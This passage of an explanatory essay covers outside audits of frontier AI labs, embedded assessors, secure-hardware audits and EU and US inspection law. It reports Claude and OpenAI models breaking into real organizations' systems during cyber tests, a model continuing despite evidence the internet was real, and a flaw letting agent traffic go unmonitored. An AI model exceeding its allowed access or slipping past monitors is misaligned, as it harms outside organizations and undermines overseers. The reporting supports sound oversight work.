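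| Documents and staff | Incident logs, monitoring systems, engineers | Gaps between what the company promises and what it does |

An auditor can have the last kind of access without the others, for example by interviewing engineers without inspecting the weights. Most outside tests have examined little besides the model's outputs. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models before release.

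Stephen Casper and colleagues made the standard case against limiting auditors to a model's outputs in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). An auditor who sees only outputs has to look for failures by trial and error. With the weights, the auditor can calculate which changes to a prompt push the model toward a forbidden answer, or retrain the model briefly to see whether a dangerous ability comes back. Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to see documents, such as records of how the company trained and tested the model.

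Later arguments put more emphasis on the company around the model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) objects to testing only the finished model shortly before release, because some of the worst risks arise earlier, while the company is using the model internally, and many depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to do this kind of work, but there is good evidence for it, including a flaw at Anthropic that nobody could have found by asking Claude questions. In March 2026 one employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that changing a single software setting made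 the system misclassify agents' traffic, which would then probably go unmonitored.

An auditor can measure how often summaries misstate the hospital's charts using only the summaries and the charts.

Deeper access also tends to reduce what an auditor can publish. METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.2 in September through the API, with some information from Anthropic, then studied the same version with much more internal information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, although METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. By contrast, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* from a single company document. Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed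 that review but did neither.

Three reports are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense because an auditor with more access will see more information that competitors would want. Readers then have to take more on trust, so the auditor's independence matters more as access deepens.

### METR's review of the break-ins

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In these tests, a model tries to retrieve hidden data from a fictional target. The prompts said the models had no internet access, but they did. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) identifies Irregular as the testing partner and reports Anthropic's explanation that the two companies had misunderstood each other.

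Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four such incidents and an agreement for METR to investigate them independently. METR had eight weeks, which it and Anthropic could agree to extend. It could read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who had permission to share confidential information.

The agreement was useful before METR had reported anything. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had found three incidents. While assembling transcripts for METR in August, Anthropic's staff found the fourth in a set that the search had missed. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged, and found no other case as severe.

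METR appears not to have published its findings on these incidents by early December, so the most detailed account still comes from Anthropic, whose models did the damage. Its September assessment is harsher than its first account in July, which described the incidents as closer to operational failures because Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation. For the September assessment, researchers reran Claude Mythos 5 from chosen points in its transcript after editing the evidence it saw. Making it clearer that the internet was real did not meaningfully change what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks the model's reasoning was biased toward continuing the task.

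Anthropic's researchers could also examine the model's activations, but these gave only weak evidence that its statements differed from its internal state. Complete transcripts and the ability to rerun the model were more informative in this case. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI investigating a similar incident, in which OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Charnock and colleagues report that the investigators could not query the model involved and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. An audit agreement should therefore name the model versions that the auditor may run.

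Outside testers can also cause harm. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, deliberately left internet access on while testing Mythos 5, as was its normal practice at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations. They had not agreed to take part, and neither a provider nor an auditor can consent on behalf of a stranger whose server the model attacks. Auditors should therefore be allowed to test a model's hacking skills only if they cut it off from the internet.

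### OpenAI's four assessors

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would work inside the company as embedded assessors (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*).

| Assessor | Subject | Planned output |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Two public reports |
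| Goodfire | Model internals, to monitor and debug training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), then probably its monitoring | Two assessments |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behavior | One public report |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of a six-week stay from early December. Transluce's staff work in OpenAI's offices on OpenAI's devices. They can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has kept for internal use, and can read the reasoning those models write before answering. OpenAI decides whether to grant Transluce's requests for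 more access, but Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

Transluce itself says the pilot is not comparable to employee-like access, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, approves of the choice of partners and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to run the pilot, but thinks it breaks that promise. Many AI safety researchers also think the pilot falls far short, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

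If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, Transluce first goes to its contact at the company. It can then appeal to executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also take concerns directly to the committee. This is better than having no appeal, but the final decision stays within OpenAI's organization.

Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI pays for the computing. OpenAI approves each member of the team and can screen them for conflicts of interest. Its protocols also provide for conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which make people wait before taking certain jobs. Charnock and colleagues give a precedent from American banking, where some senior examiners must wait one year before accepting paid work from a bank they supervised.

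Goodfire is harder to regard as independent. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the work looks much like contracting. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Its work may well make models safer, but the public shouldn't count it as an outside check.

The publication terms let OpenAI ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. A separate rule covers conversations with employees. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was off for a week, for example, Apollo may publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, perhaps from logs. If OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal.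 The rule keeps unverified claims out of the reports, but gives OpenAI a good deal of control over facts that nobody wrote down.

Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the ones outsiders know least about. The board's committee will get the complete findings, so the people overseeing OpenAI could learn of a serious problem that the public doesn't know about.

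*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay is sensible for a security hole that someone could exploit, but it is harder to justify for a finding that the company has overstated its safeguards, because it then mostly protects the company's reputation.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR goes further on paper. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team in October. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), an article from the Ukrainian outlet InternetUA, lists the main terms. Anthropic cannot veto publication. It can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture,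 and METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified. But the assessment that METR published three weeks later came under a broader rule, which let Anthropic redact any non-public information. The narrower rule still needs to be tested on a report that Anthropic does not want published.

All these companies admitted assessors by choice and need not invite them back. Transluce's published terms give it no right to stay beyond six weeks, and a fuller assessment in early 2027 is intended but not guaranteed. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, that it is too close socially to people at AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees.

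Gyges is right that an auditor has no power over a company that can send it home, but he is too dismissive of the information such an auditor can provide. One METR employee with three weeks' access found several holes that Anthropic had not known about and could then fix. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least quarterly, a stated reason whenever a company denies access, and a route to the board for serious concerns. It would be easy to add a right for the auditor to announce that access had ended early and give the company's stated reason. A company could still end an embarrassing audit, but it could not hide that it had done so.

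### Testing a model without handing it over

Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, thinks expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Others would find it hard to repeat what an assessor learned by working in an office for a month. Two experiments tried a more repeatable method. They put the model and the auditor's test together in a trusted execution environment, so neither side had to show the other its secrets.

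Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed the first.

1. The auditor encrypts its test program and questions, and the provider encrypts its weights, so that only the approved environment can open them.
2. The test runs, and one overall result comes out. The hardware signs a statement that ties the result to fingerprints of the model, the program and the questions, and a public log records it.
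3. When a customer later uses the model in such an environment, another signed statement confirms that the audited model produced the answer.

Because the questions stay secret, a provider can't train its model on them beforehand. The researchers tried the design on Amazon's protected machines with a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, using 500 prompts from each of three standard tests.

| Setup | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | Score on a general-knowledge test |
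|---|---|---|---|
| Protected CPU | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% |
| Ordinary CPU, same number of cores | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% |
| GPU | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% |

The protected version of the audit cost 2.2 times as much as running the same model on an ordinary CPU, and about 48 times as much as running it on a GPU. The paper's introduction gives the GPU ratio as 21.7, but by the paper's own figures that is the cost of the ordinary CPU relative to the GPU. At 1.84 tokens per second, a 500-token summary of a chart would take four and a half minutes.

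The lower scores may be a more serious problem than the price. The protected machines had too little memory for the full model, so the researchers compressed it. Their system can prove that the compressed copy came from the original, but not that the two behave alike. A hospital using the full model would therefore be relying on an audit of a slightly different model.

Newer hardware removes much of this difficulty. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports a test by Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, on protected GPUs from Tinfoil, which sells this service and published the article. The model, GLM-5.1, ran on eight GPUs and has about 744 billion parameters, roughly 90 times as many as the Llama model. The auditor's software copied out activations as each layer ran, while the weights stayed inside the protected hardware.

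The protection made these runs 33 to 38 percent slower, compared with about 7 to 11 percent for ordinary use of a model. The slowdown is greater because the auditor's tool has to step in between layers. The main processor normally sends the GPU a whole recorded sequence of instructions in one command, but here it has to send hundreds of separate commands, each over an encrypted link.

Those percentages exclude the delay from the inspection tool itself. In one comparison, a run took 0.445 seconds normally, 1.567 seconds with an inspection tool attached, and 2.168 seconds with both the tool and the protection. With both, the run took almost five times as long as normal, mostly because of the tool, which would slow an auditor down on any machine. That delay is acceptable for an occasional audit.

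The test used GLM-5.1, whose weights are public, so it gives evidence about speed but not about whether a secretive company would accept the arrangement. Activations also carry information about the model that produced them, so the two sides would still have to agree on how much to release. Such a test could not have found the faulty setting in Anthropic's monitoring, because it examines a model, not a company. It would suit a hospital that wanted to compare several providers' models on the same secret set of invented patient charts before choosing one.

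### When the evidence is a customer's conversation

Somebody has to look at real conversations to find out how often an assistant fails on real medical charts and whether the alerts from a provider's monitoring are correct, because invented charts can't show either. A provider can agree to show an auditor its own secrets, but it needs the hospital's permission to show the hospital's prompts, and the physicians and patients usually haven't agreed to this. Anthropic has the right to redact customer data from METR's reports, but METR's staff may already have read the data by then.

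So far the embedded assessments have concentrated on training and on the companies' internal use of AI, so they have mostly avoided the problem of outsiders' access to user logs. It will come up if auditors start to examine how models treat the public, and Reuel and colleagues list it among the field's open problems. Where the hospital stores its own text under its own key, the provider can't let an auditor read it, so the auditor has to ask the hospital.

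Random sampling limits how many people's conversations an auditor reads, and it works well for finding common faults. At ChatEHR's hallucination rate, 100 summaries would contain about 73 hallucinations. But if a fault occurs in one conversation in a thousand, the auditor has to read about 3,000 conversations to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it.

The hospital could first use software to remove identifying details. Suppose a chart contains 50 of them and the software finds 99 percent. If misses are independent, about 40 percent of such charts will still contain at least one. A rare disease may identify a patient even when the software misses nothing. Software set to remove anything that might identify a patient could also delete the age and weight an auditor needs to check a dose.

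Aggregate statistics expose less. In 2024 Anthropic's researchers described a system called Clio, in which Claude sorts conversations into groups, describes each group and discards groups that are too small, so that analysts see only the remaining descriptions and totals. But an auditor has to trust the software that did the sorting. Totals can also reveal what one person did. If one table shows that 12 of a department's 40 physicians asked about their own mistakes, and a second table without Dr. Lee shows 11 of 39, anyone who compares them can tell that Dr. Lee was one of the 12.

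An opt-in pool contains only conversations whose users agreed to share them. WildChat, a public collection from 2024, gathered a million ChatGPT conversations by offering users free access in return. Such pools are good for open research because anyone can check the results, but they are poor for measuring misuse because someone planning a poisoning is unlikely to opt in. A physician who opts in also can't consent for the patient whose chart she pasted into the conversation.

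The hospital's best plan is probably to combine error totals with a small sample of conversations. The auditor's program would run inside protected hardware, count errors and release only the totals. Hospital clinicians would read 100 conversations to check the program's work. The auditor should choose those conversations, since the hospital could pick flattering ones. The auditor would need to read text only if the clinicians and the program disagreed badly, and would do so under a confidentiality agreement with the hospital. The hospital's contract with its provider should also specify whether the provider's auditors may see flagged prompts, because a clause that permits "authorized reviewers" could easily include them.

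### Researchers nobody invited

A company that chooses its auditors may avoid the ones it expects to be difficult. Researchers can test a public chatbot without an invitation and publish the results unredacted. But the terms of service often forbid attempts to get around safeguards, so researchers who try may lose their accounts or face legal threats from the company.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies for two commitments. One is a legal safe harbor, a promise not to sue over good-faith research that follows accepted rules for disclosing flaws. The other is a technical safe harbor, which would protect people doing this research from losing their accounts, for example by letting an independent body vet them or by giving them a fair appeal. They considered companies' own researcher-access programs an inadequate substitute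 because the company chooses the researchers.

Attackers may claim to be researchers, and a classifier can't distinguish the two when either sends 500 variations of a forbidden prompt. Protection therefore has to depend on what people do, such as registering an account and a test plan beforehand and reporting what they find. Registering with a university or another independent body instead of the company would keep the company from preparing for the test. The company could still suspend an account that looked dangerous, and restore it once the independent body confirmed the registration.

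American law gives these researchers only partial protection. Since 2022 the Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the main computer crime statute for good-faith security research. This policy does not stop a company from suing, and research into bias or bad medical advice may not count as security research. In 2024 the Copyright Office recommended against exempting AI researchers from the law on breaking digital locks. It reasoned that the obstacles researchers described came from the companies' control of their platforms, not from that law. A company's own promise would therefore reduce the risk more than the proposed exemption would have.

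An AI provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic can promise not to sue researchers, but that promise doesn't bind the provider's customers. If a researcher testing a hospital's chatbot opens a real patient's record, the hospital can still sue. A hospital that wants outside testing could publish its own promise not to sue researchers who use invented patients, stop at the first real record, keep no copy and report the flaw at once, though it could not waive the patient's right to complain.

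## Answering a regulator that can inspect without consent

OpenAI can dismiss its embedded assessors more easily than it can refuse the European Commission. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents from companies that make general-purpose AI models, test the models itself, and fine companies that refuse. The EU's AI Act grants these powers, and the Commission's AI Office exercises them. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that it applies to any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is established, so it covers American companies too.

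The European Commission explains that makers of the most advanced models had to comply with the rules from August 2025, a year before it could enforce them. These companies must tell the Commission when they are developing such a model, and must assess and reduce its systemic risks, meaning dangers large enough to affect the EU as a whole. They have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

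### From a letter to a withdrawn model

The procedure normally starts with a letter. *Article 91* lets the European Commission request the technical documentation that a provider must keep anyway, plus any other information it needs to judge whether the provider complies. The letter must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and warn of the fines for wrong or incomplete answers. Before sending it, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" in which the provider can explain itself. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* treats these requests as the foundation of enforcement, because the AI Office can't judge compliance without reliable information about how companies trained their models and what the models can do.

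The European Commission's text of *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate the model if the answers are insufficient. The Office can also do this to investigate systemic risks, for example after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. It must first consult a board of national representatives, but it does not need the provider's agreement. The Commission can request access through the provider's API or other technical means, including source code.

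The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted less than two weeks before enforcement began, specifies that the Commission may request the model's weights, access to the machines that host it, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while using it. The Commission can ask for everything the provider's own employees can reach. Each decision has to state the means, the components and the time limit, and the access must suit the purpose of the evaluation. A provider should use the purpose requirement to ask for a separate copy of the model with no live traffic. The Commission can send its own prompts to test whether a model helps poisoners, so it doesn't need to see a hospital's charts.

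The Commission can also require the provider to stop logging the Commission's access, as far as necessary to protect the evaluation. This keeps the test questions secret, but removes the record that would show whether an inspector had copied something without permission. The Commission could solve this by keeping its own log, which a court could examine later.

The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the testing. Providers may object with reasons but cannot veto an appointment. When the Commission judges the experts' independence, it must consider shared ownership and staff, and any contracts with a provider over at least the previous 12 months. Apollo Research and Transluce, which have agreements with OpenAI, might therefore find it harder to be appointed, although the rule does not exclude them automatically. The Commission may have to choose between experts who know a company's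 systems well and experts with no recent ties to it.

*Article 93* lets the European Commission, after an evaluation, request steps to comply with the Act, measures against a systemic risk if the evaluation raised serious and substantiated concern, and the restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model. Under the implementing rules, the Commission can also order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the evidence at first sight shows a violation.

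Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages. The provider gets the documents mentioned in the findings, with other parties' secrets removed, and its outside lawyers and experts can usually see the full file. The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. Each investigative step restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years, not counting time spent in court.

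The European Commission's text of *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3 percent of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It applies to providers that intentionally or negligently break the rules, ignore a request for information, or refuse access to the model. For a provider with a turnover of €10 billion:

- 3 percent of turnover: €10 billion × 0.03 = €300 million
- The fixed amount: €15 million
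- Maximum fine: €300 million

The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Below that, the fixed amount applies, so a start-up with a turnover of €100 million could be fined 15 percent of it. These are ceilings, and the Commission has to consider how serious the violation was and how long it lasted.

The Commission's power under Article 92 is compulsory because refusal is expensive. The Commission still needs the provider's engineers to give it access, and the article does not authorize anyone to force entry and copy the weights. A provider that values its secrets at more than €300 million could refuse and pay the fine, but it would then face Article 93, and losing the European market would probably cost it far more.

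### The inquiries into Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models had broken into outside organizations' systems during tests, were the first companies to face these powers. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on October 14 that the Commission had sent both companies requests for information about the breaches and whether they had affected any organizations in the EU.

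By early December the Commission had not gone further. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that it had sent the requests and was assessing the replies. So neither company has publicly refused anything, and the Commission has not announced an evaluation under Article 92.

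*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development on a model before its provider places it on the market. The break-ins happened during tests, so a company could argue that the Act did not yet apply. But people familiar with the matter, cited in the same paper, think the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

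The Act's text offers some support to both sides. Article 55 requires makers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. That wording would achieve little if everything a company did in development were exempt. But a company could reply that the duty begins only once the model is on the market, and then also covers how the company built it.

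Much of the case may therefore depend on whether the testing took place before or after the model's release in Europe. The exclusion covers only activity before release, so it would not help a company that was testing a model it had already released there. An unreleased model is a harder case, because the exclusion also does not cover testing "in real world conditions", and a model that reached the real internet was arguably in those conditions. However, the Act defines such testing as taking place outside a simulated environment to gather data, and these companies believed they were running simulations. No court has ruled on the exclusion, so these are inferences from the text.

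The exemption would be a weak reason to ignore the first letter anyway, because the Commission can't tell whether a test was exempt until it knows which model the company tested and when. Article 91 seems broad enough to cover those questions. A company that expects to win on the exemption should answer them and save its objection for the next stage.

### When the regulator inspects a product

The rules discussed so far apply to models. Other rules govern AI systems, the products that people build with models, and the responsible authority depends on who built the model and who built the system. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gives the AI Office exclusive authority over most systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also made the underlying model, as with ChatGPT. But if a European hospital builds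 an assistant on OpenAI's model, a national authority supervises the assistant. A hospital that only uses ChatGPT also stays under national supervision, because it is a deployer unrelated to OpenAI.

The AI Office has powers beyond Article 92 over the systems it supervises. Its officials can enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. If someone obstructs them, the national authority must help and can call the police. Where national law requires a judge's approval, the AI Office must apply for it. The judge checks that the planned measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive but may not decide whether the inspection is necessary. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can review the legality of the AI Office's decision.

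The AI Office can impose penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover for each day a provider refuses such an inspection. For the provider with €10 billion in annual turnover, the maximum is about €1.4 million a day, which would reach €300 million after roughly seven months.

A company that receives a request from the AI Office about one of these products should check whether it is a "simple request" or one made by formal decision. The company does not have to answer a simple request, though any answer it gives must be correct. It has to comply with a request made by formal decision.

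The AI Office can also order a company to retain all data and documents it considers necessary to assess compliance. This could affect zero data retention, because the AI Office could apparently order OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that OpenAI had promised to delete. Information collected under these powers may be used only for the purposes of the AI Act, so it should not become an easy source of evidence for unrelated investigations.

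Article 74 sets separate access rules for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks emergency patients. The supervising authority gets full access to the provider's documentation and to the data used for training and testing, where its work requires this. It can see source code only after a reasoned request, and only if the code is necessary for judging whether the system meets the Act's requirements and checks based on the data and documents have failed or proved insufficient. Article 92 has no requirement to exhaust other methods before asking for a model's source code.

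Authorities cannot yet use much of this, because the Omnibus postponed the underlying duties. Those duties will apply to emergency triage systems from December 2, 2027, and to AI in products such as medical devices from August 2, 2028. An authority that inspects a triage system before December 2, 2027 has few high-risk requirements to check it against.

### The inspector at the door in American law

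American law generally lets people refuse an inspector who has no warrant. In *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), a San Francisco tenant repeatedly turned away housing inspectors without a warrant, and the city prosecuted him. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the Fourth Amendment protected his refusal, but it also made the warrant easy to get. An inspector needs only reasonable standards for choosing which homes to inspect, such as the age of the buildings or the time since the last inspection, and doesn't need evidence that a particular home violates the code. The Court still allowed inspections without a warrant in emergencies.

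On the same day, in *See v. City of Seattle*, the Court extended this protection to the private parts of business premises, in a case about a locked warehouse that the fire department wanted to inspect. It also held that a business should be able to have a judge review an agency's demand for records before it suffers any penalty for refusing.

*Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) applied the rule to a national inspection program. A workplace safety inspector came to an Idaho plumbing and electrical business that the agency had selected without a complaint. The owner refused to let the inspector past the customer area. The Court ruled for the owner, even though the statute authorized inspections without a warrant. The government argued that requiring warrants would ruin surprise visits. The Court replied that most businesses would consent without one, and that an inspector could get a warrant without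 telling the owner.

Closely regulated industries are an exception. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), police inspected a Brooklyn junkyard without a warrant and found stolen vehicles. The Court upheld the search because people who enter a heavily regulated trade have a reduced expectation of privacy. It set three conditions:

- The government has a substantial interest in regulating the industry.
- Inspections without a warrant are necessary to make the regulation work.
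- The statute replaces the protection of a warrant by telling owners to expect inspections and limiting their time, place and scope.

The Court kept this exception narrow in *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015). A city ordinance required hotels to show their guest registers to the police on demand, and an owner who refused risked six months in jail. The Court struck it down because owners could not have a neutral person review the demand before they had to comply. It noted that it had treated only four industries as closely regulated: liquor, guns, mining and junkyards. It added that officers who reasonably suspect an owner will alter the register before a hearing can guard it until then.

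### If an AI provider refused

The Supreme Court has never decided whether an AI provider may turn an inspector away, so the following is inference from these older cases. Suppose Congress created an AI inspectorate, and an inspector arrived at a provider's office without a warrant and asked for the model's weights and monitoring logs. The provider could probably refuse without penalty. The inspector could return with a warrant, which would require no evidence of wrongdoing if it were based on a neutral plan, such as one to visit every large developer once a year. Someone who ignored the warrant could go to jail for contempt of court.

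The agency might prefer to subpoena the logs, which would give the provider time to ask a judge to narrow the request. Logs are much easier to delete than a hotel's register, so a judge should be willing to order the provider to preserve a sealed copy during the dispute. The inspector would not need permission to buy an ordinary account and test the public model, just as the safety inspector in Idaho could stand in the area open to customers.

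The provider's position would be weaker if courts treated frontier AI as closely regulated, though today they probably would not. The four recognized industries face detailed rules aimed specifically at them, and AI companies have few such rules at the federal level. The industry's youth would not by itself prevent courts from treating it as closely regulated. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), which upheld warrantless mine inspections, the Court pointed out that counting only years of regulation would exclude new and dangerous industries such as nuclear power. In *Patel* it stressed that hotels pose no clear and significant risk to the public. A provider whose models have broken into other companies' systems could not easily make that argument about itself.

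Congress could therefore probably bring frontier developers within the exception by regulating them in detail, though a law that let inspectors take anything at any time would still fail *Burger*'s third condition. Whether the exception applies has limited practical importance, because agencies can easily get administrative warrants. Under American law, refusing an inspection usually delays it by a few days and brings it before a judge, but seldom prevents it.

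European law relies less on review before compliance. A provider can challenge a Commission decision in the EU's courts, but must obey it in the meantime unless a court suspends it. This lets the Commission inspect sooner when a model is dangerous. But if the Commission wrongly demands a model's weights, the provider may win its case only after the inspectors have seen them.

### What American authorities can require now

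The United States has no federal power comparable to Article 92. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, has tested models by agreement with their makers. OpenAI wants Congress to give CAISI a larger role. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* argues that the federal government should lead testing of the most advanced systems because no state can match its expertise and access.

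Anthropic's June 2026 proposal is stronger than OpenAI's from the same month. It would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests, whereas the evaluator in OpenAI's proposal could not block a release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* compares Anthropic's proposal to the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft. Anthropic's proposal would also reduce the need to inspect without consent, since a company that refused testing would presumably have no approval to sell its model.

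Until Congress acts, authorities have to use narrower powers.

| Authority | What it can require | After a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Trade Commission | Documents and written answers about possible unfair or deceptive practices | It asks a court to enforce the demand |
| Department of Health and Human Services | Access to the premises and records of hospitals, and of contractors that handle charts for them, to check compliance with health privacy law | Financial penalties |
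| Food and Drug Administration | Inspection of medical device makers | Refusal is an offense |
| California, under its frontier AI law | Published safety plans, reports of critical incidents, and summaries of risks from models used internally | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, from January 1, 2027 | Published safety plans and incident reports within 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |

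The Federal Trade Commission is probably the most useful of these for checking a provider's promises. If a company advertises zero retention but keeps the text, the agency can investigate it for deception and demand internal records. The Food and Drug Administration may have no role in the hospital's case, because software that only summarizes charts may not count as a medical device.

California's law, in force since January 2026, depends on what companies disclose. Large developers must normally report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law doesn't let officials enter a developer's offices or run its models, though the attorney general can subpoena records in an investigation. New York's law creates an oversight office in its Department of Financial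 Services, but gives it no power like Article 92's. A state official who doubts a company's published safety plan can ask questions and sue, but can't send engineers to check that the monitoring works.

China has had a broader duty since August 2023. Article 19 of its interim measures on generative AI requires providers to cooperate with official inspections. On request, they must explain the source, scale and types of their training data, their rules for labeling it, and how their algorithms work, and provide technical and data support. Inspectors must keep trade secrets and personal information confidential. The measures contain nothing like *Patel*'s review before compliance, and a provider that refuses to correct a violation may have to suspend its service. But they apply only to services offered to the public in China. A hospital's internal assistant or a model still being tested by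 a company would probably fall outside them, so China has its own version of the research exemption.

### Records that only the hospital can decrypt

All these powers depend on the inspected company being able to produce what the inspector wants. It may be unable to if the text is in the hospital's storage and encrypted with the hospital's key, as it can be under OpenAI's Private Safety Processing.

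The duties in Articles 91 and 92 fall on the provider. The Commission could demand OpenAI's index, its alerts and the code of its classifiers if it needed them to assess compliance. OpenAI could not hand over the physician's question about opioids, because OpenAI cannot read it. The implementing rules require providers to ensure that technical constraints do not "materially impede an appropriate evaluation", and the Commission might argue that a customer's key is such a constraint. But the rule is probably better read as concerning access to the model, which the Commission can evaluate thoroughly without any patient's chart.

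OpenAI's software reads the text during automated review, so the Commission might instead ask OpenAI to make that software save a copy. The articles do not clearly permit this, and it would turn a power to evaluate models into a way of searching hospitals. Attested code would also make the change hard to hide, because a key service under the hospital's control would not release keys to the altered software. The Commission could more plausibly use Article 93 to make OpenAI change how it stores future records, though this would not decrypt old ones. It could do so only after an evaluation had raised serious concern about a systemic risk.

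An authority that wants the text therefore needs power over the hospital, and several already have it. Under the GDPR, a data protection authority can order the hospital and its processors to provide all the personal data the authority needs for its work, though national law may limit this where doctors owe professional secrecy. In the United States, the Department of Health and Human Services can require access to charts when it checks compliance with health privacy law. In both cases, the hospital would have to use its key or face a penalty.

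The American health privacy rules also offer a sensible way to handle requests for records that someone else holds. If a hospital or its contractor lacks information the department wants because another party has sole possession of it and won't provide it, the hospital or contractor must certify this and describe its efforts to get the information. Under a similar rule for AI providers, OpenAI could answer a regulator honestly by naming the hospital as the keyholder, and the regulator would then have to justify its request to the hospital.

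If the hospital, the provider and an independent reviewer each hold a share of the key, and any two shares open a record, a regulator with power over the provider and the reviewer could get the text without involving the hospital. A hospital that accepts this arrangement should have the contract limit the reviewer to cases of serious misuse and require notice of any official demand, unless the law forbids notice.

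## Answering police, courts and intelligence agencies

Police and people who bring lawsuits mostly want to read conversations, whereas a regulator can usually test a model without reading any. They are investigating what somebody said or did, and the AI system holds the evidence. Suppose a patient dies of an opioid overdose the day after the emergency physician asked the hospital's assistant about a lethal dose. A detective wants to read everything the physician typed that week. He could ask her, the hospital, the cloud company or the model's provider, but if he suspects her, he will probably ask one of the others first.

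### What the demand can compel

Under the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 US law written for email and similar services, police must meet a higher legal standard to get a conversation than to get an account holder's name. Intelligence agencies and private litigants have other legal tools.

| Demand | What the person asking must show | What it can produce |
|---|---|---|
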